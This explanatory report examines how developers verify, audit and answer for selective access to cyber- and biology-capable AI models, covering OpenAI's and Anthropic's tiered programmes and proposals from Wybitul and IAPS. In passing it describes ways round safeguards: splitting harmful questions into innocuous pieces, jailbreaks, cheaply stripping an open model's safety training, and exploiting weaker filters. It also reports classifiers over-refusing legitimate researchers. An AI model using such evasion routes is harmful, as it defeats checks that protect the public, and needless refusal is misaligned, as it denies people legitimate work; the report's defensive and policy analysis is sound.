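# Verifying, auditing and answering for selective access to dual-use AI models

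## What it means to share a powerful AI model selectively

Selective access means that a developer or government gives some people and organisations the full abilities of an AI model and withholds them from everyone else. It applies to models that can find and exploit software flaws or carry out advanced work in biology, since attackers can use those skills as readily as defenders or drug researchers can. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the US companies behind the GPT and Claude models, set up programmes that give only customers they have approved access to their least restricted models. Companies call this trusted or managed access; a neutral name is verified access.

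### One request, two senders

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) gives an example that shows why a developer would check who is using its model. A user asks the model to "create a proof of concept with the exploit" for CVE-2025-55182 and to document it. CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws. This one is in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and exploiting it lets an outsider run code on someone else's server. An ordinary account gets a warning, or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that reports whether a system runs an affected version. An account that OpenAI has approved for security work gets a deliberately vulnerable test server, exploit code that breaks into it, and notes on fixing the flaw.

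Now suppose two people send the request, using the same words and links. One maintains the software and needs to confirm that the patch works, while the other wants to break into sites whose owners have not installed it yet. Any filter that looks only at the text, however good, has to treat them alike. If it refuses, the maintainer may ship an untested fix, and if it complies, it helps the attacker break in. OpenAI had made much the same point when it launched its programme in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as a phrase that could begin a responsible repair or a break-in.

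Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls the two errors over-refusal and under-refusal. He also points out that asking users to explain themselves doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can invent a job and an employer as easily as a maintainer can state real ones. The warning in OpenAI's example invites the user to try rephrasing, which helps an attacker as much as a maintainer. Under-refusal also allows an attacker to split a plainly harmful question into innocuous ones that each pass the filter, then combine the answers.

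Wybitul's remedy is to use facts from outside the conversation. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and the developer attaches a check to each. The system then classifies every answer and compares its category with the user's credentials. In an example from pathogen biology, users must prove their identity to get laboratory protocols for gene editing, and show a biosafety certificate to get answers about how antibodies recognise viral surface proteins. Wybitul presents this as a concept and says nobody has validated the classification step for this purpose.

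The argument for checking users is stronger where a model already refuses than where it now answers freely. Offering a check in place of a refusal gives honest users another option and takes nothing from them, although it keeps attackers out only if it is hard to pass. Adding a check to answers that are now freely available puts a new burden on users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude check on every pathogen question would affect only 0.85% of queries, but nearly all of that burden would fall on biologists.

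In this example, exploit-writing is a *dual-use capability*, an ability that is as useful for attack as for protection or research. The maintainer and the attacker both want to be *recipients*, the people or organisations that receive a restricted model or capability. The *gatekeeper* decides between them, and could be the developer, a government or another body. An *access tier* is a level of permission that sets which capabilities a recipient may use and under what conditions.

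### Four ways to share a model

Developers can publish a model, keep it private, or choose an option in between. These options differ in how much control the developer keeps after someone starts using the model.

| Way of sharing | What the developer can see | What the developer can limit | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface with safety classifiers | Requests and answers, tied to an account but often not to a confirmed person or purpose | Topics, and the speed and volume of use | The account, or the whole model |
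| Fewer safeguards for checked users | Requests and answers, tied to a known person or organisation | Which safeguards come off, for whom and for what work | The recipient's tier, or all access |
| Early preview for governments or evaluators | Whatever testers send through the developer's interface; less if they work in a sealed environment | Duration, subjects and depth of access | The preview, but not what the testers have learned |
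| Downloadable weights | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | Licence terms, with no technical means of enforcing them | No copy that someone has already downloaded |

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, giving an example of each of the top two rows. Claude Fable 5 went to the public behind safety classifiers, separate programs that label requests or answers by risk and can block or reroute them. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted. By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no rerouting. Anthropic also reports in the system card, its published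 safety assessment, that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, as intended. Both results are Anthropic's own measurements, and the company admits that the classifiers also catch harmless requests.

Access tiers can differ in which safeguards they remove, so they need not run in a single order from least to most access. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones. A higher tier can also offer a more permissive model without offering a much more capable one. OpenAI writes that its first GPT‑5.5‑Cyber preview is mainly more permissive than GPT‑5.5 and is not meant to be significantly more capable. In OpenAI's example, a user follows up by asking to run the same exploit against a live address. The approved account on ordinary GPT‑5.5 gets a refusal, while the GPT‑5.5‑Cyber account gets an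 attack workflow and a successful test run on a local copy. The request as printed does not establish that the user owns the address. The permission comes with the account, so OpenAI pairs this tier with stronger verification and monitoring.

Hosting a model lets the developer keep a record of its use. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Under any form of hosted access, closing an account prevents further use but doesn't remove exploits the model has already written for the user.

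Early previews, by contrast, let outsiders examine a model before or around its release. When three leading AI labs pledged to give the UK government early access to their models, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, noted that nobody had yet put the pledge into practice and doubted that early access would be enough on its own. By June 2026 such testing was producing findings. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had made progress in a brief window towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. How much an evaluator can find depends on the depth of access. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying safety claims, classifies governance rules using a scale of access that runs from testing a model's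 behaviour, through reading the developer's documentation, to partial and then full access to the model's internals.

Open weights are the least restricted form of access, since anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run it beyond the developer's later control. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a host gives up monitoring, rate limits, revocation, safeguard updates, investigation of abuse and the option of retiring the model with each copy. Users can also remove the safeguards themselves. Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2‑Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They grant that openness allows private local use and independent auditing and reduces dependence on a few firms, and they would keep weights open for less capable models. NTIA's *Restrict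 the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of policy options from a US government agency, includes two intermediate approaches. One is to license the firms that receive weights, and the other is staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns what the model does in use. A licence identifies who received the weights but does not let the developer monitor the machine on which they run.

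### Structured access, then and since

The idea behind the hosted forms comes from *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), first posted on 13 January 2022. Shevlane used the name for an arrangement in which people use an AI system through a controlled interface without ever getting a copy of it. In the abstract, Shevlane makes the developer responsible for restricting how people use the system and for stopping them from modifying it to get round the restrictions.

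Shevlane's example was GPT‑3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Researchers sent inputs to copies that OpenAI hosted, companies needed its approval to build the model into products, and its rules banned uses such as targeted political advertising. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for general readers, Shevlane connects this form of access to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects may be irreversible by the time they become clear. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it or narrow its scope when problems appear. He also noted that OpenAI alone decided which uses to permit, and he suggested handing those decisions to a trusted and neutral third party, perhaps followed by government regulation.

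Developers have since made considerable technical progress. The GPT‑3 rules governed applications, whereas the programmes of 2026 give permissions to verified people and organisations and use classifiers to enforce them on each request. Researchers have also designed secure enclaves, sealed computing environments in which an outsider could verify claims about a model without taking the model away. There has been less progress towards a neutral third party. In September 2026 Toh and Jain were still recommending that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers, and they reported that developers were currently assigning tiers under their own frameworks.

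*Position Paper* (2024) argues that model access is a governance question. The stakeholders it names include company staff, regulators, safety organisations, outside researchers and the public. Who decides on access matters because too little caution towards any of these groups could spread dangerous abilities, while too much could concentrate power or stifle research.

### Verifying, auditing and answering for use

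Proposals for selective access involve three tasks, and many disagreements come from treating one of them as if it covered all three. *Verification* happens before access and establishes who the recipient is. *Auditing* happens during use and compares what the recipient does with what the gatekeeper approved. *Accountability* comes afterwards and establishes who is responsible when someone misuses access or a gatekeeper wrongly refuses it.

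Verification uses a method from banking, the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a firm confirms a customer's identity and purpose before serving them. Banks developed these checks under laws against money laundering, to stop criminals from moving funds through anonymous accounts. They also monitor whether payments fit what the customer told them. AI developers can copy the identity and purpose checks fairly directly. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its vetted cyber programme, asks for additional identification and a professional use case, and OpenAI states there that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Monitoring is harder to copy, because a suspicious payment passes through the bank's own books, whereas an exploit does its damage on a machine that the developer never sees.

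The React exploit shows what goes wrong when one job is missing. Without verification, the developer again has to guess from the text, and its access log (the record of who used the model, when and for what) contains whatever name the attacker gave.

Without auditing, a developer that verifies a maintainer in March cannot tell whether the account is being misused in June. A thief may have taken over the account, or an employee may have started aiming exploits at systems the company does not run. OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins from users of its most permissive models, which makes account theft harder but does not prevent misuse by an employee.

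Without accountability, a hospital might learn from the log exactly which account produced the code used to break into its systems, and still not know whether to pursue the user, the user's employer or the developer that granted access. A developer that doesn't have to answer for the harm also has less reason to check users carefully. The lack of accountability also hurts honest maintainers whose applications are rejected. Recourse, meaning a way to get a refusal or withdrawal of access explained, reviewed and reversed, would let them object.

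Verification, auditing and accountability also depend on each other. Wybitul expects simple identity checks, which cost under $2 per user, to serve mainly as a deterrent and a trail for investigators. If so, the checks are worth little unless somebody keeps the records and somebody acts on them.

### How the question became practical in 2026

- **5 February:** OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, as OpenAI announced.
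- **April:** Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and software providers, as Anthropic later recounted.
- **14 April:** OpenAI added tiers in which more verification unlocks more capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).
- **9 June:** Anthropic released its public and restricted versions together, as covered in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026); it later suspended and then restored access to both.
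- **26 June:** The US government was reportedly seeking to approve GPT‑5.6 customers one by one, according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* (2026).
- **5 November:** OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*; OpenAI rated its cyber risk "Critical" and limited it to verified customers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*.
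- **2 December:** AISI said that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own, as reported by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

People take five main positions on selective access. Some would let developers decide who gets access, because they know their models and can act quickly. Others accept restrictions but want their main purpose to be differential access, shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. A third group wants government to decide, and a fourth wants published rules and an independent body. A fifth doubts that access control should be the main tool.

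They disagree on four questions. Does checking who users are show what they will do? Can anyone audit use without exposing the users' work? Who answers for misuse, and who can appeal a refusal? How much time does restricted access provide before similar abilities reach everyone?

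## The case for letting developers check their own users

Developers currently decide who gets the full abilities of their models, and they can argue that they should continue to do so. A developer trained the model and tested its abilities, so it knows better than an outsider which safeguards matter. It also hosts the model, so it can monitor how customers use it and cut one off immediately. And it can start checking users before any law exists. When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it said it expected many cyber-capable models, some with open weights, to be widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have its own models first.

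In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI also argues from fairness that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company would rather publish objective criteria, mainly identity checks, and automate them over time, so that any legitimate defender who meets them, whether a bank or a lone researcher, gets access.

The claim about monitoring use is fairly easy to test, because both companies limit access where they can't monitor it. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might come with limits for customers whose data it does not retain and for those who reach the models through another company's platform. Anthropic restricts its programme on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic normally requires.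 If monitoring were a pretext for control, neither company would have much reason to turn away paying customers it can't monitor.

But training a model doesn't help a developer check whether an applicant really works for a hospital. So OpenAI and Anthropic have had to build their own ways to verify customers, and they started with opposite approaches.

### OpenAI: one procedure for thousands of defenders

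Trusted Access for Cyber began on 5 February as a pilot with two routes. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, after which OpenAI's safeguards interrupted their security work less often. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The top tier got GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 trained to refuse less. It could also reverse-engineer compiled software, that is, work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI at first limited this model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals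 verified themselves online, while enterprises requested access for a whole team. On 16 April, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named some of the organisations that had signed up, including Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase.

OpenAI's identity check is ordinary. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes it as a photo of a government ID that the company Persona processes. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI combines the ID with know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.

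OpenAI tightened its login rules to make verified accounts harder to steal. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting. Organisations could instead attest that their own single sign-on resisted phishing. In August OpenAI announced that every individual member would need a hardware security key from 1 September, and its help pages later gave existing members until 1 October. The key must hold a login credential that can't be copied off it, and OpenAI checks signed information from the key to confirm the key's model. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Members who don't meet the requirements return to standard access, and those who lost access over their security setup must verify their identity again.

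OpenAI revised the tiers on 10 August. According to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the new Daybreak Blue level removes the external, system-level guardrails that can block requests to GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general model. The model itself still refuses requests it was trained to decline. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which refuse far less often.

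OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, among them building chains of exploits and getting round a login.

| Model and access level | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures how often a model complies with a request, not whether the resulting exploit works. Still, the gap is too large for these limits to explain. Blue makes almost no difference for requests like these, so the check that matters is the one on who gets access to Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and the third row supports this. People whom OpenAI had already approved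 for its most permissive model still got no answer to more than two in five of these requests.

The levels have since become less uniform. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, but GPT‑6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. OpenAI had delayed Astra after it showed critical hacking abilities in testing. GPT‑6 Cyber requires a further approval beyond Red, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from network addresses on an agreed list. Enterprises complete an intake process with OpenAI, and then an owner of the organisation's account switches on access for a particular project. They can also use both levels inside Amazon's cloud (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

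OpenAI also found a technical fault in its own verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, apologised and told their owners to reapply, without promising to readmit them. The episode supports the claim that a developer can revoke access quickly. It also shows that an automated check can make the same error for many people at once, which a person reviewing applications one by one is less likely to do.

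### Anthropic: from chosen partners to an application form

In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to a list of organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models spread. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the number of first partners at roughly 50, while Axios reported about 40 in April. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access.

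Anthropic chose these partners by how much harm an attack on them would do. It estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Every new partner also had to meet its security requirements. This is a sensible way to ration something scarce, but it leaves out nearly everyone. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

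According to The Tech Portal, an Indian technology news site, Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and the industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic to object, arguing that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. The June expansion included India, though Anthropic didn't name the recipients.

Anthropic first reached everyone else through Fable, the public version it released alongside Mythos in June. It has since changed Fable's limits, and allowed Fable 5.1, released in September, to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them.

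Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat, coding and office products, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures come from Anthropic itself, as does the assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. The figures are also relative, so they don't show how many requests the classifiers still block or how many of those come from honest users. A fall in blocks can mean that a classifier has got better at telling attackers from defenders, or that the developer has decided to allow more. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, and attributed part of that improvement to allowing more, specifically to letting people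 search for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also took applications from people whose work was repeatedly blocked by the classifiers on Fable or its other models. Under the earlier form of the Cyber Verification Program, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants could ask to do high-risk work with a defensive purpose, such as exploiting a known flaw, but not work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security reviewer reports that a request about a worm, a type of self-spreading malware, went through after Anthropic approved the reviewer's application, although nothing about the worm had changed. This is one person's account, but it is a real-world example of the two-senders problem, because the outcome depended on context outside the conversation.

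In October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers covering its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The details below come from its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
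| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What Anthropic wants besides identity | A description of the work; organisations also attest to basic login controls | Evidence of real security work, plus controls on devices and networks and background checks on staff | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
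| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were running longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The checks differ in kind as well as in strictness. For Defense Access, Anthropic relies on an identity document or business registration and on what applicants say about themselves, while for Red Team Access it relies on outside bodies. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation from a body such as CREST or with recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference. This evidence is much harder to fake than a job description. Requiring it also favours firms with a track record, which may be what Anthropic wants.

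Approval covers work on the recipient's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on a client's code needs separate approval for each service, and its staff must review the results before the client sees them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 21 August 2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can keep steering the model, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore put Mythos behind Claude Security, its own code-scanning product, which returns findings and fixes without letting the customer prompt the model during a scan. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use this even if they are outside the verification programme.

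When Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, the restricted model was much less exclusive than it had been in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still describes it as available to "vetted organizations", but under the programme's rules an individual researcher on a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, show a passport and possibly take a live selfie, and get an answer in about two days. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier without needing new approval for the current models. Anthropic then brought Mythos 5.2 to AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive US government work, where verified public-sector security teams can use it if they meet extra conditions. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reports that this is the first region where approved customers may apply Mythos to data covered by US arms-export rules.

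Access opened more slowly in biology. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding support for scientists* in August that Fable would go on blocking professional biology and drug-development questions, and that researchers in those fields would stay on its Opus models for now. It had also enrolled the first participants in a separate programme developed with the US government. That programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, described as invitation-only in September. By November, organisations could apply. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards create a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers.

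### Few recipients checked closely, or many by one procedure

In April, Anthropic chose the organisations whose protection it judged most important, then checked that they could keep the model secure. OpenAI checked that applicants were who they claimed to be and did the work they described. A volunteer who maintains an obscure but widely used library might pass OpenAI's checks but never come to Anthropic's attention.

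When a company checks each applicant closely, few people could misuse or leak access, and the company can know each recipient by name. But most defenders have to wait, possibly until attackers have something similar. A standard procedure reaches the small teams that need help most, but each extra member adds an account that someone could steal or abuse, and the company hasn't reviewed most members individually.

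By the autumn both companies had settled on much the same compromise, a quick check for ordinary defensive work and a slower one for attack work. They still differ in that OpenAI opened Daybreak Red to approved individuals as well as organisations, while Anthropic allows only organisations to do exploit development. The compromise seems right if the lower tier withholds the dangerous material, and OpenAI's completion figures suggest that Blue does. Anthropic's tiers depend on a finer distinction. Defense Access allows people to validate a vulnerability and Red Team Access allows them to develop an exploit, but the usual way to prove that a flaw is real is to exploit it. Anthropic's classifiers therefore have to separate two parts of the same activity, and the company warns approved users that some of their requests will still be blocked by mistake.

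### Matching each answer to the user's credentials

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly grant permission by account. Wybitul's 2025 proposal would grant it for each answer separately, which is more precise but harder to build. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, and the system would release the answer only if the user had proved every credential that category requires.

The table applies this rule to Wybitul's categories from pathogen biology. The three users are examples, and the virologist is assumed to hold both credentials.

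| Request | Anonymous student | Lab technician with a verified ID | Virologist with a verified ID and a biosafety certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a vaccine prepares the immune system (basic knowledge, no credential) | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A gene-editing protocol (moderate risk, ID needed) | Refusal, with an offer of an ID check | Answer | Answer |
| Which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise (high risk, certificate needed) | Refusal, with a note of what is missing | Refusal, with a request for the certificate | Answer |

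Every cell assumes that the classifier categorizes the answer correctly. If it files the protein answer under basic knowledge, every cell in the bottom row becomes an answer, and if it files the vaccine answer under high risk, a student is refused schoolbook biology. For uncertain cases, Wybitul suggests letting the answer through but logging it more closely and reviewing it before the user sees it. Constitutional Classifiers, an existing safety system that Wybitul uses as a benchmark, wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries.

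The rule should make it harder to assemble a forbidden answer from innocent-looking pieces, because it restricts the pieces too. That works only if at least one essential piece is something honest people rarely need. Wybitul is somewhat encouraged by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists precursors as well as finished weapons, but concedes that some dangerous knowledge may break down entirely into pieces that ordinary research can't do without.

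A developer could build the classifier by training a separate model for each set of permissions or by filtering one model's answers. Separate models are robust because the forbidden knowledge isn't there to extract, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of them. Filtering is practical today, but the filter is often less capable than the model it checks, and an attacker can exploit the difference. OpenAI's Cyber models are mainly more permissive versions of its ordinary models, rather than models with different knowledge, so a jailbreak of the ordinary version could still expose much of the same skill.

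Wybitul's third option is new, and he calls for gated expert modules inside a single model. They would work roughly like this:

1. The developer starts with a trained model and removes the knowledge in each restricted category, a process called unlearning.
2. It trains a second model to imitate the cleaned one, and gives it a small extra module for each category.
3. During that training, lessons from restricted material update only the matching module, a technique called gradient routing. The rest of the model never absorbs them.
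4. When a user asks about virology, the model has to switch on the virology module to answer well. A program outside the model notices and looks up the user's credentials.
5. If the user lacks them, the program stops the answer.

The approach is attractive because an attacker who avoids the check by keeping the module switched off also loses the knowledge stored in it. But the design depends on the unlearning step, and Wybitul notes that many unlearning methods hide knowledge without removing it. If traces stay in the main model, an attacker can reach them without the module.

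ID services and biosafety certificates already exist, and developers already filter answers. When Wybitul wrote, the classification step was untested and the expert modules had only been proposed. Anthropic's public models now offer partial evidence for the filter option, since their classifiers separate cybersecurity from biology and treat each differently. That distinction is much coarser than the one between a gene-editing protocol and a question about surface proteins. Credentials are also a problem, because a certificate issued in one country may have no equivalent in another. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in this position, which brings back the case-by-case judgement that OpenAI hoped to automate.

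### Judges in their own cause

The obvious objection is that developers have a stake in the access decisions they make. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of advantage in the security business, so whoever grants access helps decide which security firms get ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos, while outside firms can't yet apply to sell tools that let customers prompt the model themselves. There are good safety reasons for that rule, and Claude Security doesn't let customers prompt Mythos either, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rule is due to safety and how much to commercial interest.

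OpenAI replies that objective criteria leave little room for favouritism. This is truer of some parts of the process than others. Anyone can read which hardware keys qualify, but OpenAI won't tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and its support staff can't overturn the decision. Anthropic publishes much more about the evidence it accepts, but keeps some broad grounds for refusal. The October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* includes among these an applicant's legal environment, the risk that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns, but they are matters of judgement on which a company has no special expertise.

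The companies can also move the limits themselves. In May OpenAI listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for approved users. In August it illustrated the benefits of GPT‑5.6‑Cyber with a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's stored cookies, which can include the tokens that keep someone logged in. Professional testers need such tools to simulate an intruder on a client's machine, so the two positions may be consistent. OpenAI decided for itself whether they are, and it could publish the decision as a product feature.

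The companies also say they don't want to act alone. Anthropic reviews its highest tier jointly with the US government, and OpenAI gave GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to the British and American government testing bodies so that they could examine its abilities and safeguards. Anthropic also wants Glasswing to push institutions towards new operating norms, and in the longer term it aims to help the industry create standards for powerful cyber models. These shared rules would mostly cover how defenders should find and patch flaws, and they wouldn't bind Anthropic in choosing its customers.

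The developers' best reply is probably that a company's imperfect check is better than a refusal for everyone, if those are the only options. Wybitul argues that honest users lose nothing when a check replaces a refusal, but that isn't quite true when those users compete with each other. Suppose two firms bid for the same contract to test a bank's defences, and Anthropic approves one of them for Mythos while the other waits for a decision. Before the programme, neither firm had the model and they competed on equal terms, so the waiting firm has lost something even though its own access hasn't changed.

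## The case for using access to give defenders an advantage

A developer that checks its own customers mainly needs to know whether each applicant is safe to admit. Supporters of differential access also want these decisions to put defenders ahead of attackers. By that standard, a programme can keep out every attacker and still fail if hospitals and power companies are no harder to break into than before.

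The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out this position in *Asymmetry by Design*, a report published in May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic launched Glasswing. In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the legal and policy site Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall coining the term in that report. IAPS complained that developers judged a cyber capability by the harm attackers could do with it and rarely asked which defenders could safely use it. Refusing everyone creates what IAPS calls an "offensive overhang", in which attackers keep improving with stolen, home-built or open models while defenders do not.

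### Tighter access for more dangerous abilities

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a later memo for government, summarises the report's three approaches, which become more restrictive as a model's abilities become more dangerous.

| Approach | Abilities it suits | Who gets them | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open models already offer | Everyone, or chosen defenders whom the developer courts with discounts, early access and technical help | Little oversight, so attackers benefit too |
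| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk ones | Defenders who pass checks, in tiers | Complicated checks, which can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders |
| Deny by Default | The highest-risk ones, such as those that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state | A few closely vetted defenders or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

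IAPS wants some defenders to benefit even under Deny by Default. The owner of a model that is too dangerous to share could still use it to run test attacks on other organisations' systems, or to find software flaws and report them to the makers.

Of these, Manage Access is closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic now do. In IAPS's sample tiers, makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to write proof-of-concept exploits, but not to plan a detailed attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary model.

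### Choosing the defenders

A developer following IAPS's procedure starts by measuring its model's skill. IAPS suggests a scale that AISI uses, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (an experienced practitioner) to 6 (the hackers of a well-funded state). It advises developers to go by the highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5. The procedure uses skill as a proxy for risk because estimating risk directly would require knowing attackers' costs, motives and alternatives. IAPS notes that existing tests mostly measure attack skills, so a high score is a reason for caution but doesn't show which defenders would benefit.

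Next the developer sets a specific goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source libraries, and lists the defenders who could help. It rates each of them on criticality, meaning how much depends on them, and on maturity, meaning how well they protect themselves and whether they have the people and systems to put a new AI tool to work. IAPS names these groups to favour:

- **Keystone defenders** are both critical and mature. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and national cyber agencies are examples.
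- **Low-maturity critical actors** run essential services but can't easily adopt AI tools, as with many energy and water operators.
- **Force multipliers** are skilled but less critical, such as independent bug hunters and university researchers. They come behind the other groups in priority.

Suppose a model scores 5 at finding software flaws. Microsoft would use it directly on its own code. An independent researcher might get access inside a locked-down online laboratory, and would be among the first to lose it if the next model were much more dangerous. The rural water utility is a harder case. IAPS makes it a top priority because people depend on it, but also advises developers to give advanced access only to organisations that meet minimum standards, including the capacity to adopt the tools. The utility fails that test almost by definition. Developers can follow both pieces of advice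 only if somebody else uses the model on the utility's behalf. IAPS accepts this, and advises developers to also consider the firms that supply and monitor the operators' equipment.

### Identity, capability limits and monitoring

IAPS sorts the technical controls into identity, capability limits and monitoring. Identity checks begin with an application. The developer or an outside body then checks the applicant's legal status, security practices and sometimes its staff. Users must log in securely each time, for instance with a hardware key. IAPS suggests using an outside body when the applicant competes with the developer, which would partly address the objection that developers have a stake in the access decisions they make. Permission can also expire when a particular job ends.

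Developers can limit a whole model by capping the number of requests or the computing time for each, or limit only its cyber skills by withholding a command line or blocking requests for exploits. They can give defenders an advantage by raising the caps for security work. IAPS also suggests giving defenders a narrow model that keeps only the cyber skills of a general one, so that someone who stole access to it would get no help with biology, though it says the methods for doing this need more research.

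Monitoring can cover login records, the volume and timing of requests, and the content of requests and answers. Content is the most useful of these for spotting misuse, but it is also the most awkward to share because it can expose clients' data or gaps in a defender's own security. IAPS thinks encryption and secure enclaves could make this less of a problem.

### One scheme from start to finish

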